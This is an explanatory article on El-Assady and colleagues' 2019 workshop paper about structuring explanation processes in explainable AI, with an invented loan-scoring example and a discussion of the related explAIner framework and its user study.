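# "Towards XAI: Structuring the Processes of Explanations" by Mennatallah El-Assady and co-authors (2019)

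## The 2019 paper and the question it asks

"Towards XAI: Structuring the Processes of Explanations" is a 2019 workshop paper on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the research on making the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its eight authors, then at the University of Konstanz in Germany, treat explaining as a process with parts that someone can design, whereas much technical work treats an explanation as a single output.

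### Black boxes and what XAI methods return

This research is needed because of how people build modern AI. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. In machine learning, as *Emerging Perspectives in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Ramos, Suh and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the programmer gives a learning algorithm examples of how a function should behave, and the algorithm produces the function. The result, called a model, consists largely of numbers that the algorithm adjusted during training. Anyone with access can print those numbers, but a large neural network has so many, interacting in so many ways, that nobody can tell from reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. People call such a model a "black box" because they can see what goes in and what comes out but understand little of what happens in between.

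In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) describe the problems that opaque models cause. Developers who cannot see why a model fails resort to slow trial and error. When a model's decisions affect the public, as in self-driving cars, people need some reason to trust them. European data protection law also puts pressure on businesses to justify automated decisions to consumers.

One well-known product of XAI research is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They illustrated it with a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME briefly lists the features that most influenced the prediction. Sneezing and headache count toward flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can check that list against medical knowledge and decide whether to believe the prediction.

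LIME produces the list using only the black box's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a much simpler model, a weighted sum of features, to the results, with the copies closest to the original case counting most. Formally, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimizes L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the black box, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the case, π defines "near", and Ω penalizes complexity. For Ω, Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit of *K* features per explanation.

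Lists like this can expose serious faults that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME then showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

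Other methods return other artifacts. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

LIME's procedure takes the reader into account in two ways. The features must be things a person recognizes, such as words, and *K* limits how many there are. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that machine-learning practitioners may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay readers may prefer a few weighted features. They added that *K* could in principle be as large as a user can handle, but they kept it constant in their own paper and left the alternatives to future work.

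### Product and process

The list of symptoms is the product of an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2018) adopts the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's observation that explanation is both a process and a product, but argues that there are two processes. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them; this selection is the product. In the social process, an explainer (the party giving the explanation) transfers knowledge to an explainee (the party receiving it), generally through interaction. The goal is for the explainee to know enough to understand the causes.

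Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labeled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how it arrived at eight, it highlights the legs on the picture. Later the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. Each answer is a small product, but the user's understanding builds up across the exchange. One question follows from the last answer, the medium changes from words to a picture and back, and the program has to keep track of what it has already told the user.

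Miller found reasons in the survey literature to take the social side of explanation seriously. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they rarely expect a complete list of causes. He also complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of whether an explanation helps a lay user.

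In the flu example, LIME's product is a list of the symptoms that counted toward the prediction. Someone still has to decide whether the doctor should see that list before or after forming a diagnosis, what should happen when the doctor asks why the model predicted flu and not a cold, and how to notice if the doctor has misread the list. The Konstanz paper is about decisions of this kind. The distinction between explanation as a process and as a product is still in use. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying XAI methods, treats explanation as both and describes explanations as shaped by the beliefs and background knowledge of the people who receive them.

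### The paper and its setting

Mennatallah El-Assady is the first author, followed by Wolfgang Jentner, Rebecca Kehlbeck, Udo Schlegel, Rita Sevastjanova, Fabian Sperrle, Thilo Spinner and Daniel A. Keim. El-Assady now leads a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Before that, she was a research associate and doctoral student in Konstanz's Data Analysis and Visualization group, according to Aalto University's speaker profile, *Menna El-Assady*.

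One of her fields is visual analytics, which combines automated analysis with interactive visual displays so that people can steer the analysis. Explanation therefore has a practical use. In *Minions, Sheep, and Fruits* (Jentner, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2018), four of the eight and two other researchers pointed out that users must understand the basic processes of an analysis to steer it. They had also seen experts in other subjects decline to adopt AI-based tools and keep using general-purpose software such as Excel.

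The group presented the 2019 paper at a one-day workshop on human-centered machine learning at CHI 2019, a human-computer interaction conference held in Glasgow from 4 to 9 May. The call for papers, EasyChair's *HCMLP2019* (2019), invited position papers of three to six pages by 12 February. Its discussion questions included how to define explanations, how to measure explainability and when explanations are unnecessary. The organizers, Ramos and colleagues, planned for at least two committee members to take part in the review and for talks of about ten minutes. They were most interested in work that would start a constructive discussion or offer "a compelling blueprint or vision of the future". The *Workshop Program* lists the Konstanz paper first on the Explainable AI panel, at one o'clock, followed by one paper on designing and evaluating human-centered XAI systems and another on a future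 of pervasive AI.

The paper appears under two titles. The workshop program lists it as "Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Structuring the Processes of Explanations", which is also the version Spinner and colleagues cite. The Konstanz group's publication page shortens the first half to "Towards XAI". Both versions list the same eight authors in the same order.

El-Assady, Jentner and colleagues (2019) define explainable AI in the abstract of *Towards XAI* as a process that reveals "the logical propagation of operations" by which an input becomes an output. They investigate the design space of explanation processes, the range of choices open to someone designing one, using factors from pedagogy, storytelling, argumentation, programming, trust-building and gamification. Their main contribution is a conceptual model of the building blocks of such processes, with an overview of phases,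 pathways, mediums and strategies. They also argue that researchers should study which methods of explaining machine learning are effective, and discuss open challenges and opportunities.

The paper is a conceptual proposal, and its abstract reports no experiment, participants, measure of understanding, or comparison between structured and unstructured explanations. This is normal for a position paper at a workshop whose organizers had asked for blueprints. But it means that the case for the model rests on whether its categories are useful and comprehensive enough. Any claim that the model helps people understand AI systems better would need separate evidence.

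### What six fields could teach about explaining

El-Assady and colleagues list the six fields in the abstract without giving a reason for each. Readers therefore have to partly infer what each field could contribute, though other papers from the group offer some guidance.

Pedagogy's relevance is the easiest to see, because explaining is a teacher's job. In their 2018 paper, Jentner and colleagues borrowed the idea of didactic reduction, in which a teacher simplifies a subject by making it concrete through examples, analogies and metaphors, or by leaving out details the audience does not need. The simplified content must still be technically correct, allow the missing detail to be added later, and suit the audience.

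Storytelling could teach explainers what a listener needs to hear first and what can wait, though this is an interpretation. The group's documented interest in narrative was slightly different. Jentner and colleagues proposed "metaphorical narratives", simple stories whose vocabulary belongs to neither the modeling expert nor the subject-matter expert, so that both have to translate and neither can rely on jargon.

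An explanation also resembles an argument because it makes a claim that the listener may doubt. On this reading, argumentation research would help designers decide what support a claim needs and how to handle an objection, such as the one about the octopus. In *Opening the “black box” with explainable AI* (2026), an interview with the Greek journalism organization iMEdD, El-Assady described 15 years of work in argumentation mining, which uses AI to identify the structure of arguments in texts.

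Jentner and colleagues had already drawn a lesson from programming, even though it looks like the odd one out because it is about instructing machines. Programmers use interfaces to separate what a component does from how it does it, a practice called information hiding. An explanation can likewise describe a model's general function and omit its implementation, and it may then stay valid when someone replaces the underlying model. Programmers also build large processes from small reusable parts, which may be a second lesson, though this is again interpretation.

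The same 2018 paper's account of trust-building rates users on how well they understand the method and how closely the system's output matches what they expect. Jentner and colleagues want users to be high on both. They worry most about users who understand little but like the output, because they may trust the system anyway and are open to manipulation. This suggests that explanations should aim for trust that fits the system's real abilities, even if that means less trust.

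Gamification means using elements of games outside games. *QuestionComb* (Sevastjanova, Jentner and colleagues, 2021) later applied it in a tool for linguists who label questions as information-seeking or not. The tool introduces material gradually, so that users do not face too much detail at the start, and gives continuous feedback on progress. Users responded well in the evaluation, but they were labeling data, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanations. An explanation could plausibly also be presented in stages to help a tired reader continue.

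### A definition about models, fields about people

Read literally, the definition in the abstract is satisfied once the operations between input and output are visible, and it doesn't mention a recipient. The six fields, however, are largely about the recipient: what a student can absorb, what keeps a listener's attention, and when a user ought to trust. Two of the earlier lessons from Jentner and colleagues, leaving out detail and hiding the implementation, are even advice on which operations *not* to reveal.

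There is evidence that neither disclosing how a model works nor giving an explanation that people find satisfactory is enough alone. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020), a review of studies that evaluated AI systems and explanations with users, cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on simple linear models, which researchers usually consider easy to understand. Showing people the workings of these models could overwhelm them, possibly through information overload, so full disclosure can fail to produce understanding. The review also describes a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, with 30 participants, which found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebo ones that merely looked like explanations, so people can be satisfied with an explanation that is empty.

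The two halves of the abstract can be reconciled, because revealing something means revealing it to somebody, and the word "process" leaves room for that person. Didactic reduction suggests a workable compromise, since it permits any simplification that stays technically correct. But El-Assady and colleagues do not state in the abstract how a designer should choose between a faithful account that is too complicated to follow and an easy one that is slightly false. Seven years later, in the interview with iMEdD, El-Assady said that an explanation must be both faithful to what happens inside the model and comprehensible to the people who see it. She said that two research communities mostly work on these requirements separately, and she called joining their approaches "the big challenge".

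## The parts of an explanation process

El-Assady and colleagues name the parts of their model in the abstract, but Spinner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, give the clearest account of how the parts fit together in a short paragraph. In their account, each building block explains one aspect of something, using a strategy and a medium. Pathways connect the blocks. Several blocks can form a phase, and a verification block then checks whether the user has understood.

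That paragraph contains no worked example, so here is an invented one. A lender scores loan applicants with a simple formula:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments

The model approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant earns €40,000 and has missed two payments, which gives a score of 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses the loan. Real credit models are far more complicated, but it is easy to tell whether somebody has understood this one.

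### Blocks, strategies and mediums

The lender's explanation begins with two building blocks. The first states in words the rule the lender uses to score everybody. The second shows how the lender reached this applicant's score, using two bars, +8 for income and −6 for missed payments. Because each block has its own strategy and medium, a designer can choose them separately for each aspect.

The strategy is the way a block explains, for instance from a general rule or from examples. The medium is the form in which the explanation arrives, such as words or a picture. People can easily confuse them because some combinations are so familiar, such as a rule written out as a sentence. But either can change while the other stays the same:

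| | In words | In a picture |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule | "Each missed payment takes three points off your score." | A stack of eight squares, from which each missed payment removes three |
| From examples | "Someone with your income and one missed payment got a loan." | A chart of past applicants, with approvals and refusals in different colors |

Sperrle and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for three explanation strategies. Deductive explanations start from a theory, and inductive ones start from examples. They describe the third, abductive reasoning, as inductive reasoning without all the facts, which continues as more knowledge becomes available. They call all three "known from the social sciences", so the ideas probably predate the 2019 paper.

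The lender's statement of the rule is deductive. An inductive block might show four people who all earn €40,000 and have missed zero, one, two and three payments, with scores of 8, 5, 2 and −1. The applicant then has to spot the pattern. In an abductive explanation, the applicant might start with only the refusal and guess that €40,000 was too little. The applicant would drop that guess and look for another after learning that someone with the same income got a loan. This takes several steps, so an abductive strategy is hard to fit into a single block.

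Sperrle and colleagues think the best choice depends on the audience. Examples might be more intuitive for casual users of film recommendations or social feeds, while experts looking for faults in a model need explanations that closely follow its inner workings.

### Phases and pathways

The rule and the bars both explain the refusal, so they can form one phase. A second phase might cover what the applicant could do next. With two missed payments on record, for example, an income of €55,000 would be enough, because 2 × 5.5 − 6 = 5.

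A phase is a group of blocks that belong together, and a pathway determines which block comes next. If the lender showed the bars before the rule, the phase would still contain the same blocks. El-Assady and colleagues write of "explanation and verification phases", while Spinner and colleagues put a verification *block* after a phase. The difference hardly matters when the verification is a single question, but a longer test could reasonably count as a phase.

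The lender's verification block asks what would have happened with one missed payment instead of two. The right answer is that the lender would have approved the loan, since 8 − 3 = 5. The explanation could then follow either kind of pathway:

- **Linear:** rule in words → bars → question → next phase.
- **Iterative:** rule in words → bars → question → wrong answer → rule as a picture → new question → next phase.

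Suppose the applicant answers, "Still refused, because missed payments took off six points." This is a reasonable misreading, since the second bar shows −6 but not that the six is made up of two threes. On the linear pathway, the lender can record the wrong answer but still moves on. On the iterative pathway, the lender goes back to the rule and presents it as the stack of eight squares, with a line at five. The applicant puts one group of three back and sees the stack reach the line.

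The lender should then ask a new question whose answer is much harder to guess, such as "What income would you need with two missed payments?" The first question had only two possible answers, and the applicant now knows that one of them was wrong.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied whether going back to another block would correct the mistake. Their setting was similar, a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant's score. One showed how much each factor had contributed, another showed the smallest changes that would produce a different result, and the third showed how the score would change as one factor varied. No single explanation was enough to answer all of the researchers' questions.

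The participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when it did not contain the answer, and worked one out from assumptions instead. Four of the nine thought that a factor's contribution showed how changing the factor would affect the score. One of them said of three factors with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". In the loan example, this reasoning would lead the applicant to miss more payments.

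Xuan and colleagues then gave the participants all three explanations together, and later a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable further explanation. Neither reliably corrected the misreadings. Some participants thought a second explanation confirmed the wrong conclusion they had drawn from the first.

The researchers therefore built another chatbot, which first tells users why the explanation they saw cannot support their conclusion and then offers one they can use to answer their question. They tested it online with 316 people, who answered ten questions after the chatbot was removed. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among people who saw factor contributions, those with no chatbot got 49.3 percent right. A chatbot that only pointed out the faulty inference raised this to 61.5 percent, and the full version raised it to 76.0 percent.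 With the third kind of explanation, the figures were 40.1, 49.2 and 72.0 percent.

The online study had no group that received only a further explanation, so the evidence that a further explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one, and the extra time may explain some of their advantage. It can't explain the gap between the two chatbot groups, because they took almost the same time.

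For the lender, this suggests adding a block between the wrong answer and the picture: "The bar shows −6 because you missed two payments, and each one subtracts three points." Without it, the applicant might look at the squares and still think the penalty is a fixed six points.

### Checking the recipient and checking the model

"Verification" can also mean checking whether a model works properly, and Spinner and colleagues use the word in both ways. Some participants in their user study wanted to verify existing models. In one of their scenarios, biologists use explanations to help decide which of several models identifies zoo animals most reliably.

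Suppose the lender's records show two missed payments when the applicant has missed only one. The refusal would be a mistake even if the applicant could answer every question about the rule correctly. An applicant's confusion, in turn, is not evidence that anything is wrong with the model. But checking understanding can help with checking the decision, because an applicant who understands the rule can see that the correct record would have produced a score of 5, and can complain.

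### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An applicant might answer the lender's question correctly only because they memorized the answer. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, argue that asking people to recall facts cannot test understanding. They recommend observing how people act in unfamiliar situations that require what they have learned. The lender should therefore ask about a case that did not appear in the explanation.

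It is harder to judge the understanding of someone who has memorized the formula and can apply it to any applicant. They can predict every decision, and there is nothing more to know about how this model decides, but they may not know why the lender chose those weights. Whether that is a gap in their understanding depends on what the explanation was for.

A false explanation causes a different problem. An employee might tell the applicant, "We refuse anyone with two or more missed payments." This is wrong but simple and plausible, and the applicant believes it. When asked about a case with one missed payment, the applicant correctly answers "approved". The question doesn't expose the error because the false rule and the real one give the same answer here. The answers differ for someone who earns €60,000 and has missed two payments, because the real rule gives 12 − 6 = 6, which means approval.

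A good verification question is one that people with the likely misconceptions would answer differently from the model. The designer also has to take the correct answers from the model itself, because if they come from the explanation, people who believe a false explanation will get full marks. When someone fails a test marked this way, the explanation may be at fault, in which case repeating it won't help.

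An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model works, and persuasive if people accept it. People understand the model if they can use what they know about it correctly, for instance to predict its decisions. The employee's explanation is persuasive but unfaithful. The bars are faithful, but the applicant still misread them. Sperrle and colleagues also distinguish an explanation's fidelity from its "effectiveness", which in the studies they reviewed mostly meant how convincing it was. Only two of the 21 comparative studies in their review manipulated fidelity.

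*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people saw curves and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI classified a curve by whether it had a peak or a valley in one particular stretch, which highlighting was supposed to mark. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with the correct stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. All participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

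Average accuracy was 69 percent with fully correct highlighting and 62.5 percent at the next level, though the researchers could not tell whether that difference was real. The two worst groups averaged 54 and 52.5 percent, barely better than guessing, yet 40 and 37 percent of the people in them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Even people who predicted the classifications well couldn't always name the rule. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications. Only 12 of those 23 could name the real pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, partly because an abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words. The result is still a good reason to ask people both what the model would do and why.

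Some people don't need a test. A credit analyst who designed the lender's formula would find the question about one missed payment tedious. If every phase has to end with a verification block, the model is too rigid for such users, although Spinner and colleagues say that designers should adjust the amount of guidance to the user group.

However, a job title is a poor reason to skip the check. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that an expert in one domain can be a novice in another, and Xuan and colleagues cite research by Kaur and others that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. Relying on what people do would be safer. Buschmeier and colleagues count a follow-up question as a demonstration of understanding if only someone who had understood could ask it, so an analyst who asks why one missed payment should weigh as much as €15,000 of income has already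 passed the check.

### What verification should measure

Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". Both range from shallow to deep. In the loan example, shallow comprehension would be knowing that missed payments count against you. Someone with deep comprehension could explain why two missed payments disqualify one applicant but not another. Shallow enabledness would be being able to put your own numbers into the formula, and deep enabledness would include working out the easiest way to qualify or noticing an error in the record.

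El-Assady and co-authors believe that comprehension and enabledness usually develop together, but a test of one can give the wrong impression of the other. Native English speakers know when to say "I am eating" instead of "I eat", but many couldn't explain why. A student can know the grammatical rule and still make mistakes in conversation. A refused applicant probably needs enabledness most, because they have to decide what to change and whether to complain. An official who has to decide whether the formula is acceptable needs more comprehension.

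Researchers often test understanding by asking people whether they understand, but this is a much weaker test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that measured understanding with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable." In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings like these had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy (between 0.28 and 0.43) when the highlighting was fully correct, and mostly close to none when it was less correct. Self-ratings were therefore least informative for bad explanations, which are the ones designers most need to detect.

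Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, took a broader view of understanding. They explained an algorithm to 30 people, including job-seekers and employment staff. The algorithm was designed for Austria's public employment service and was meant to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups that would receive different support. All participants saw the same flowchart with the same additional information. Ten read that information as text, ten heard it from a researcher they could interrupt with questions, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

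The participants then assessed example cases and explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat a job-seeker. They also had to say why it had classified a woman with caring duties differently from a similar man without them. The researchers searched the answers for six "facets" of understanding from the education theorists Wiggins and McTighe: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathizing and self-reflecting.

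Nobody showed all six facets, though several people combined up to four in one answer. The medium had a limited effect on which facets appeared. People who read the text had more trouble remembering and using what they had learned, while those in the dialogue group talked, interpreted, empathized and self-reflected more.

This result can't be credited to the spoken medium alone, because the dialogue group could also ask questions throughout and had a person to talk to. The participant list also shows three job-seekers in the dialogue group and none in the text group, and job-seekers were especially likely to respond with empathy. Participants couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, so the study partly measured memory.

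Not every verification block needs all six facets. Empathy may help people judge whether an employment algorithm is fair, but an applicant can understand the loan formula without it. The task of explaining why two people got different results is easier to adapt to the loan example. The lender could ask, "Your neighbor has also missed two payments and got the loan. How is that possible?" The answer is that the neighbor earns at least €55,000, but an applicant who believed the employee's false rule couldn't explain the result.

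## How the model entered the explAIner framework

In July 2019, two months after the Glasgow workshop, Spinner and colleagues posted their paper on explAIner. The name refers both to a conceptual framework for using explanations to improve machine-learning models and to software that implements part of it. The workshop model is one of eight supporting mechanisms around the framework's central loop.

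In his doctoral thesis, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging*, Spinner (2024) describes how the work on explAIner was divided. The project began with his idea of giving people easy access to explanation methods in a single interface. He led it, programmed most of the system and ran the user study. El-Assady, the first author of the workshop paper, contributed ideas about how to structure explanation methods and formalize the process of explaining. She also mainly wrote the section on the conceptual framework, which takes up the workshop model, although Spinner notes that the section contains his ideas too. Schlegel summarized the existing methods. Hanna Schäfer, the only one of the four who had not worked on the workshop paper, advised the others and helped with the study.

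### Model states and explainer modules

The framework starts from the *model state*, which is a trained model as it stands at one moment, with its inputs and outputs. A *transition function* is any change that takes a model from one state to another, written *f*: MS*x* → MS*y*. In the loan example, the lender might cut the penalty for a missed payment from three points to two:

2 × income − 3 × missed payments → 2 × income − 2 × missed payments

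The applicant with €40,000 and two missed payments would rise from 2 points to 4, which is still too low, but someone with €45,000 and the same record would now reach 5 and get the loan. Spinner describes refinement as a search through the possible states for the one that performs the task best. His thesis also widens the definition of a state to include a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), so adding a layer is a transition, whereas in the 2019 paper it produces a different model.

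An *explainer module* is a software component that takes one or more model states. It returns either an explanation, such as a picture, a description in words or a simpler stand-in model, or a transition function, meaning a suggested change. Spinner and colleagues describe these modules by five properties. Here is how LIME and saliency maps compare:

| Property | What it records | LIME | Saliency map |
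|---|---|---|---|
| Number of model states | Whether the module examines one state or compares several | One | One |
| Parts of a model state | Which of the inputs, the outputs and the model itself it uses | Inputs and outputs | All three |
| Level | How much of the data it covers | A single case | A single case |
| Abstraction | How much of the model it covers | The whole model | The whole model |
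| Dependency | What it needs in order to work | A data sample | A data sample from images or text, and a neural network |

Level and abstraction are easy to confuse. Both methods in the table explain one decision, but as the work of the entire model. A module with low abstraction covers only part of a model. HistoTrend, for example, works on a single node in a network diagram.

None of the five properties describes the person who will see the output. Dependency comes closest, because Spinner counts required domain knowledge among the things a module can depend on.

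People use the modules to understand a model, diagnose its problems, and refine it, and they can then start again with the new model state. Novices mostly need the first two tasks, while developers go back and forth between diagnosis and refinement. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a researcher has a model for self-driving cars that is more than 99 percent accurate but always fails in certain situations. Using explainer modules, the researcher finds that it fails whenever there are birds in the sky. The researcher then tries several changes to its architecture and parameters, compares the results, and repeats the process until accuracy reaches 99.99 percent.

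### Eight mechanisms around the loop

Spinner and colleagues surround the three tasks with eight "global monitoring and steering mechanisms". *Model quality monitoring* tracks figures such as accuracy and bias from state to state. *Data shift scoring* checks whether incoming data has changed enough to call for retraining. *Search space exploration* lets users look at possible improvements before they commit to one, and *comparative analytics* helps them choose between model states. *Provenance tracking* records the user's steps and decisions, and *reporting and trust building* involves justifying those decisions to other people. *Knowledge generation* is the overall goal and includes what models learn from their users as well as what users learn about models.

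The remaining mechanism is *XAI strategies*, where the explAIner paper cites the workshop paper. This mechanism covers the building blocks, pathways, phases, verification blocks and user guidance.

In his thesis, Spinner paraphrased this passage, calling it an educational strategy to group several blocks into a phase and follow them with a verification block. The word "educational" makes verification sound more optional than it does in the workshop abstract, where El-Assady and colleagues list verification phases alongside explanation phases. A designer could reasonably conclude that only students need to be checked.

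### Changing a person's mind or changing a model

The workshop model and the explAIner loop can both repeat several times, but they are less alike than this makes them look. When the refused applicant misreads the bar showing −6, the lender explains the rule again. This should change the applicant's understanding without changing the formula.

Now suppose the lender's developer looks at the same bars, notices that two missed payments cancel out €30,000 of income, decides this is too harsh and cuts the penalty. The developer also learns something, but does so to change the formula, and can stop once the formula is good enough, even if nobody else understands it. So a verification block tests the applicant, while model quality monitoring tests the formula.

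Miller uses the word "explainer" for the party giving the explanation, but in explAIner it means software that turns model states into outputs. The user does much of what Miller's explainer does, choosing the module and the case and deciding when the matter is clear.

Spinner connects the two models by using explainer modules as the building blocks. The modules use strategies and mediums, and a designer arranges them along pathways. This works well for modules that return an explanation, even in plain text, as the "look-up" module does with its encyclopedia-style entries about parts of a network. It works less well for a module that returns a transition function. Such a module might suggest "Cut the penalty to two points", but the developer would need another block to learn the reason.

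### The system in TensorBoard

Spinner and colleagues built their software as an extension of TensorBoard, a widely used tool for inspecting models made with the TensorFlow programming library. Their software has four dashboards, one for each of the three tasks and one for reporting.

The understanding dashboard shows the model as a diagram of connected nodes. Pointing at a node brings up a short description, and clicking on it opens an article that the team prepared by hand from wikis, blogs and scientific publications.

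The diagnosis dashboard has a toolbox of explainer modules. A user who chooses LIME selects a data sample. The software then runs the model on it and shows the prediction and the explanation on a card. A second card describes how the method works and how to interpret its output. In the workshop paper's terms, each card is a building block.

On the refinement dashboard, transition functions are written recommendations, each with a reason. The software picks them using rules of thumb, based on the network's architecture, the user's apparent task and the findings so far. The developer then has to make the recommended changes.

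At any point, users can save results as cards in a "provenance bar" and add notes. On the reporting dashboard, they arrange these cards into an account of what they did and why. This may be the part of the system closest to the workshop model, although Spinner and colleagues do not draw the comparison. The user becomes an explainer in Miller's sense, choosing what a colleague should see and in what order.

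The paper's worked example begins with a network that misclassifies a handwritten seven. The user first applies a saliency map and then layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backward from the network's output to show how much each pixel contributed. The system recommends convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns such as edges. After the change, the user runs both methods again, and Spinner and colleagues report that the results now show the network focusing on the relevant features.

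This case demonstrates the loop clearly, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations led to the improvement. Convolutional layers are a standard choice for images, so a developer might well have added them without looking at either picture. Spinner later wrote in the thesis that explanation methods often fail to connect a model's errors to their causes in its architecture, which leaves developers guessing. He built a second system because of this gap. The case also relies on a single image, and someone has to judge by eye whether the highlighted pixels are the right ones.

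None of the four dashboards includes a verification step. A simple one would probably be easy to add, since the software already runs the model on a chosen sample and displays the prediction. It could hide the prediction until the user has guessed it. Without such a step, a user can misread both heatmaps of the seven, follow the recommendation, and end up with a better network but a false idea of what was wrong with the old one.

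### Nine people and a set of handwritten digits

Nine people took part in the user study. Two were novices, doctoral students with a computer science background who knew the basics of machine learning but had never built a neural network. Two were "model users", doctoral students who analyzed linguistic data and had no experience with deep learning. The other five were developers, two from industry and three students, who knew TensorFlow and TensorBoard.

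Each session lasted about an hour. A member of the team interviewed the participant, introduced the system and then let the participant operate it. The participant worked through understanding, diagnosis and refinement while thinking aloud, and gave a second interview at the end. The models were one simple and one complex network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Spinner and colleagues wanted to learn where the system needed improvement and whether the framework already covered those improvements. If it did, they would count the problem as a limitation of the software alone. This made it very hard for the framework to fail, because its categories are so broad. For instance, when one participant suggested a separate stage for building models, the researchers replied that users could simulate it by starting with a minimal model and refining it step by step.

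The participants were positive about the system overall, and most agreed with the three tasks. But many wanted to merge understanding and diagnosis, a wish listed for four of the nine in the supplementary table of comments. Spinner and colleagues answered that users could already shorten, skip or repeat a task. In his thesis, Spinner concluded that these stages often overlap or happen in parallel, and he gave up the strict division in his later frameworks. El-Assady still presented all three separately in her 2021 seminar slides, *Visual Analytics Perspectives on Interactive and Explainable Machine Learning*.

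Some participants also had doubts about refinement. They thought automatic suggestions would be useful but questioned whether any system could make them well enough. All nine participants said they would use provenance tracking to communicate their results. Novices and model users mainly wanted to justify decisions with it, while developers wanted to exchange findings with colleagues. No one in the study received a provenance report, so it is unknown whether those colleagues would have understood one.

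### Distrust, complexity and the promise of guidance

Two of the complaints bear more directly on the workshop model. One was about trust, and the table of comments lists "Do not Trust Explainer Results" for six of the nine participants. Developers and novices worried about this more than model users did. Several people wanted to know how the explainer modules worked or where they came from.

The other complaint was complexity. Spinner and colleagues write that half of the participants considered the system too complex for beginners, though their table shows the comment for four of nine. The comment appears in a row about other users, so these were mostly guesses about how others would cope. Even the two novices were doctoral students with a computing background, and a true beginner might have found the system harder still or been confused by different things.

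Spinner and colleagues propose more user guidance, which their framework places under XAI strategies, as an answer to both complaints. This seems right for complexity, since the participants asked for a tutorial, a clear starting point and a checklist of tasks. These are requests for a pathway, because the participants already had a full set of tools and wanted to know what to do first and what to do next.

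Guidance is a less convincing answer to distrust, because the participants may have been right to be suspicious. In the thesis, Spinner notes that critics have found common explanation methods fragile, open to manipulation and misleading. A tutorial that made people comfortable with such a method would raise their trust without improving the method. Guidance that lets users find out when a method fails could help. One of the paper's ideas for future work would partly provide this. The system would explain its own explanations, for example by showing the simple model that LIME fits or the relevance scores that LRP produces in every layer. Users could inspect this extra information, but they would also have to understand it.

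### What the study can say about the workshop model

The requests for guidance are some evidence of the problem the workshop paper addresses. The people who made them had good access to explanations, and most were technically trained, but they still wanted someone to put those explanations in order. Their wish for a checklist doesn't show that building blocks, phases and verification would help people understand a model better.

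The team member in the room also guided participants throughout, introducing the software, explaining what they could do with it and asking questions to steer anyone who spent too long on one task. So the people who called the system complex had expert help while using it. The study doesn't show how participants would have managed alone, or whether guidance in the software could have replaced the team member.

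That person was also from the team that had built the system, which may have encouraged politeness. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) lists this kind of response bias and the appeal of novelty as difficulties in evaluating such tools. Of the papers surveyed, 90 percent reported qualitative evaluations and 37 percent reported quantitative measurements of human factors. The explAIner study was purely qualitative, had no comparison group, and collected participants' opinions about the system without testing what they had learned about the two networks.

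This was ordinary practice in the field. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, a sample that did not include explAIner. Only 19 described or measured what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight from the tool. Six relied on MNIST, and one research team in the sample had found its digits too simple to reveal much about diagnosing or refining a model. The simplicity of the digits matters for explAIner too, because nearly everyone knows what a seven should look like. A participant can use that knowledge to judge a heatmap of a digit, but might struggle to judge an explanation involving a medical scan or a loan application.

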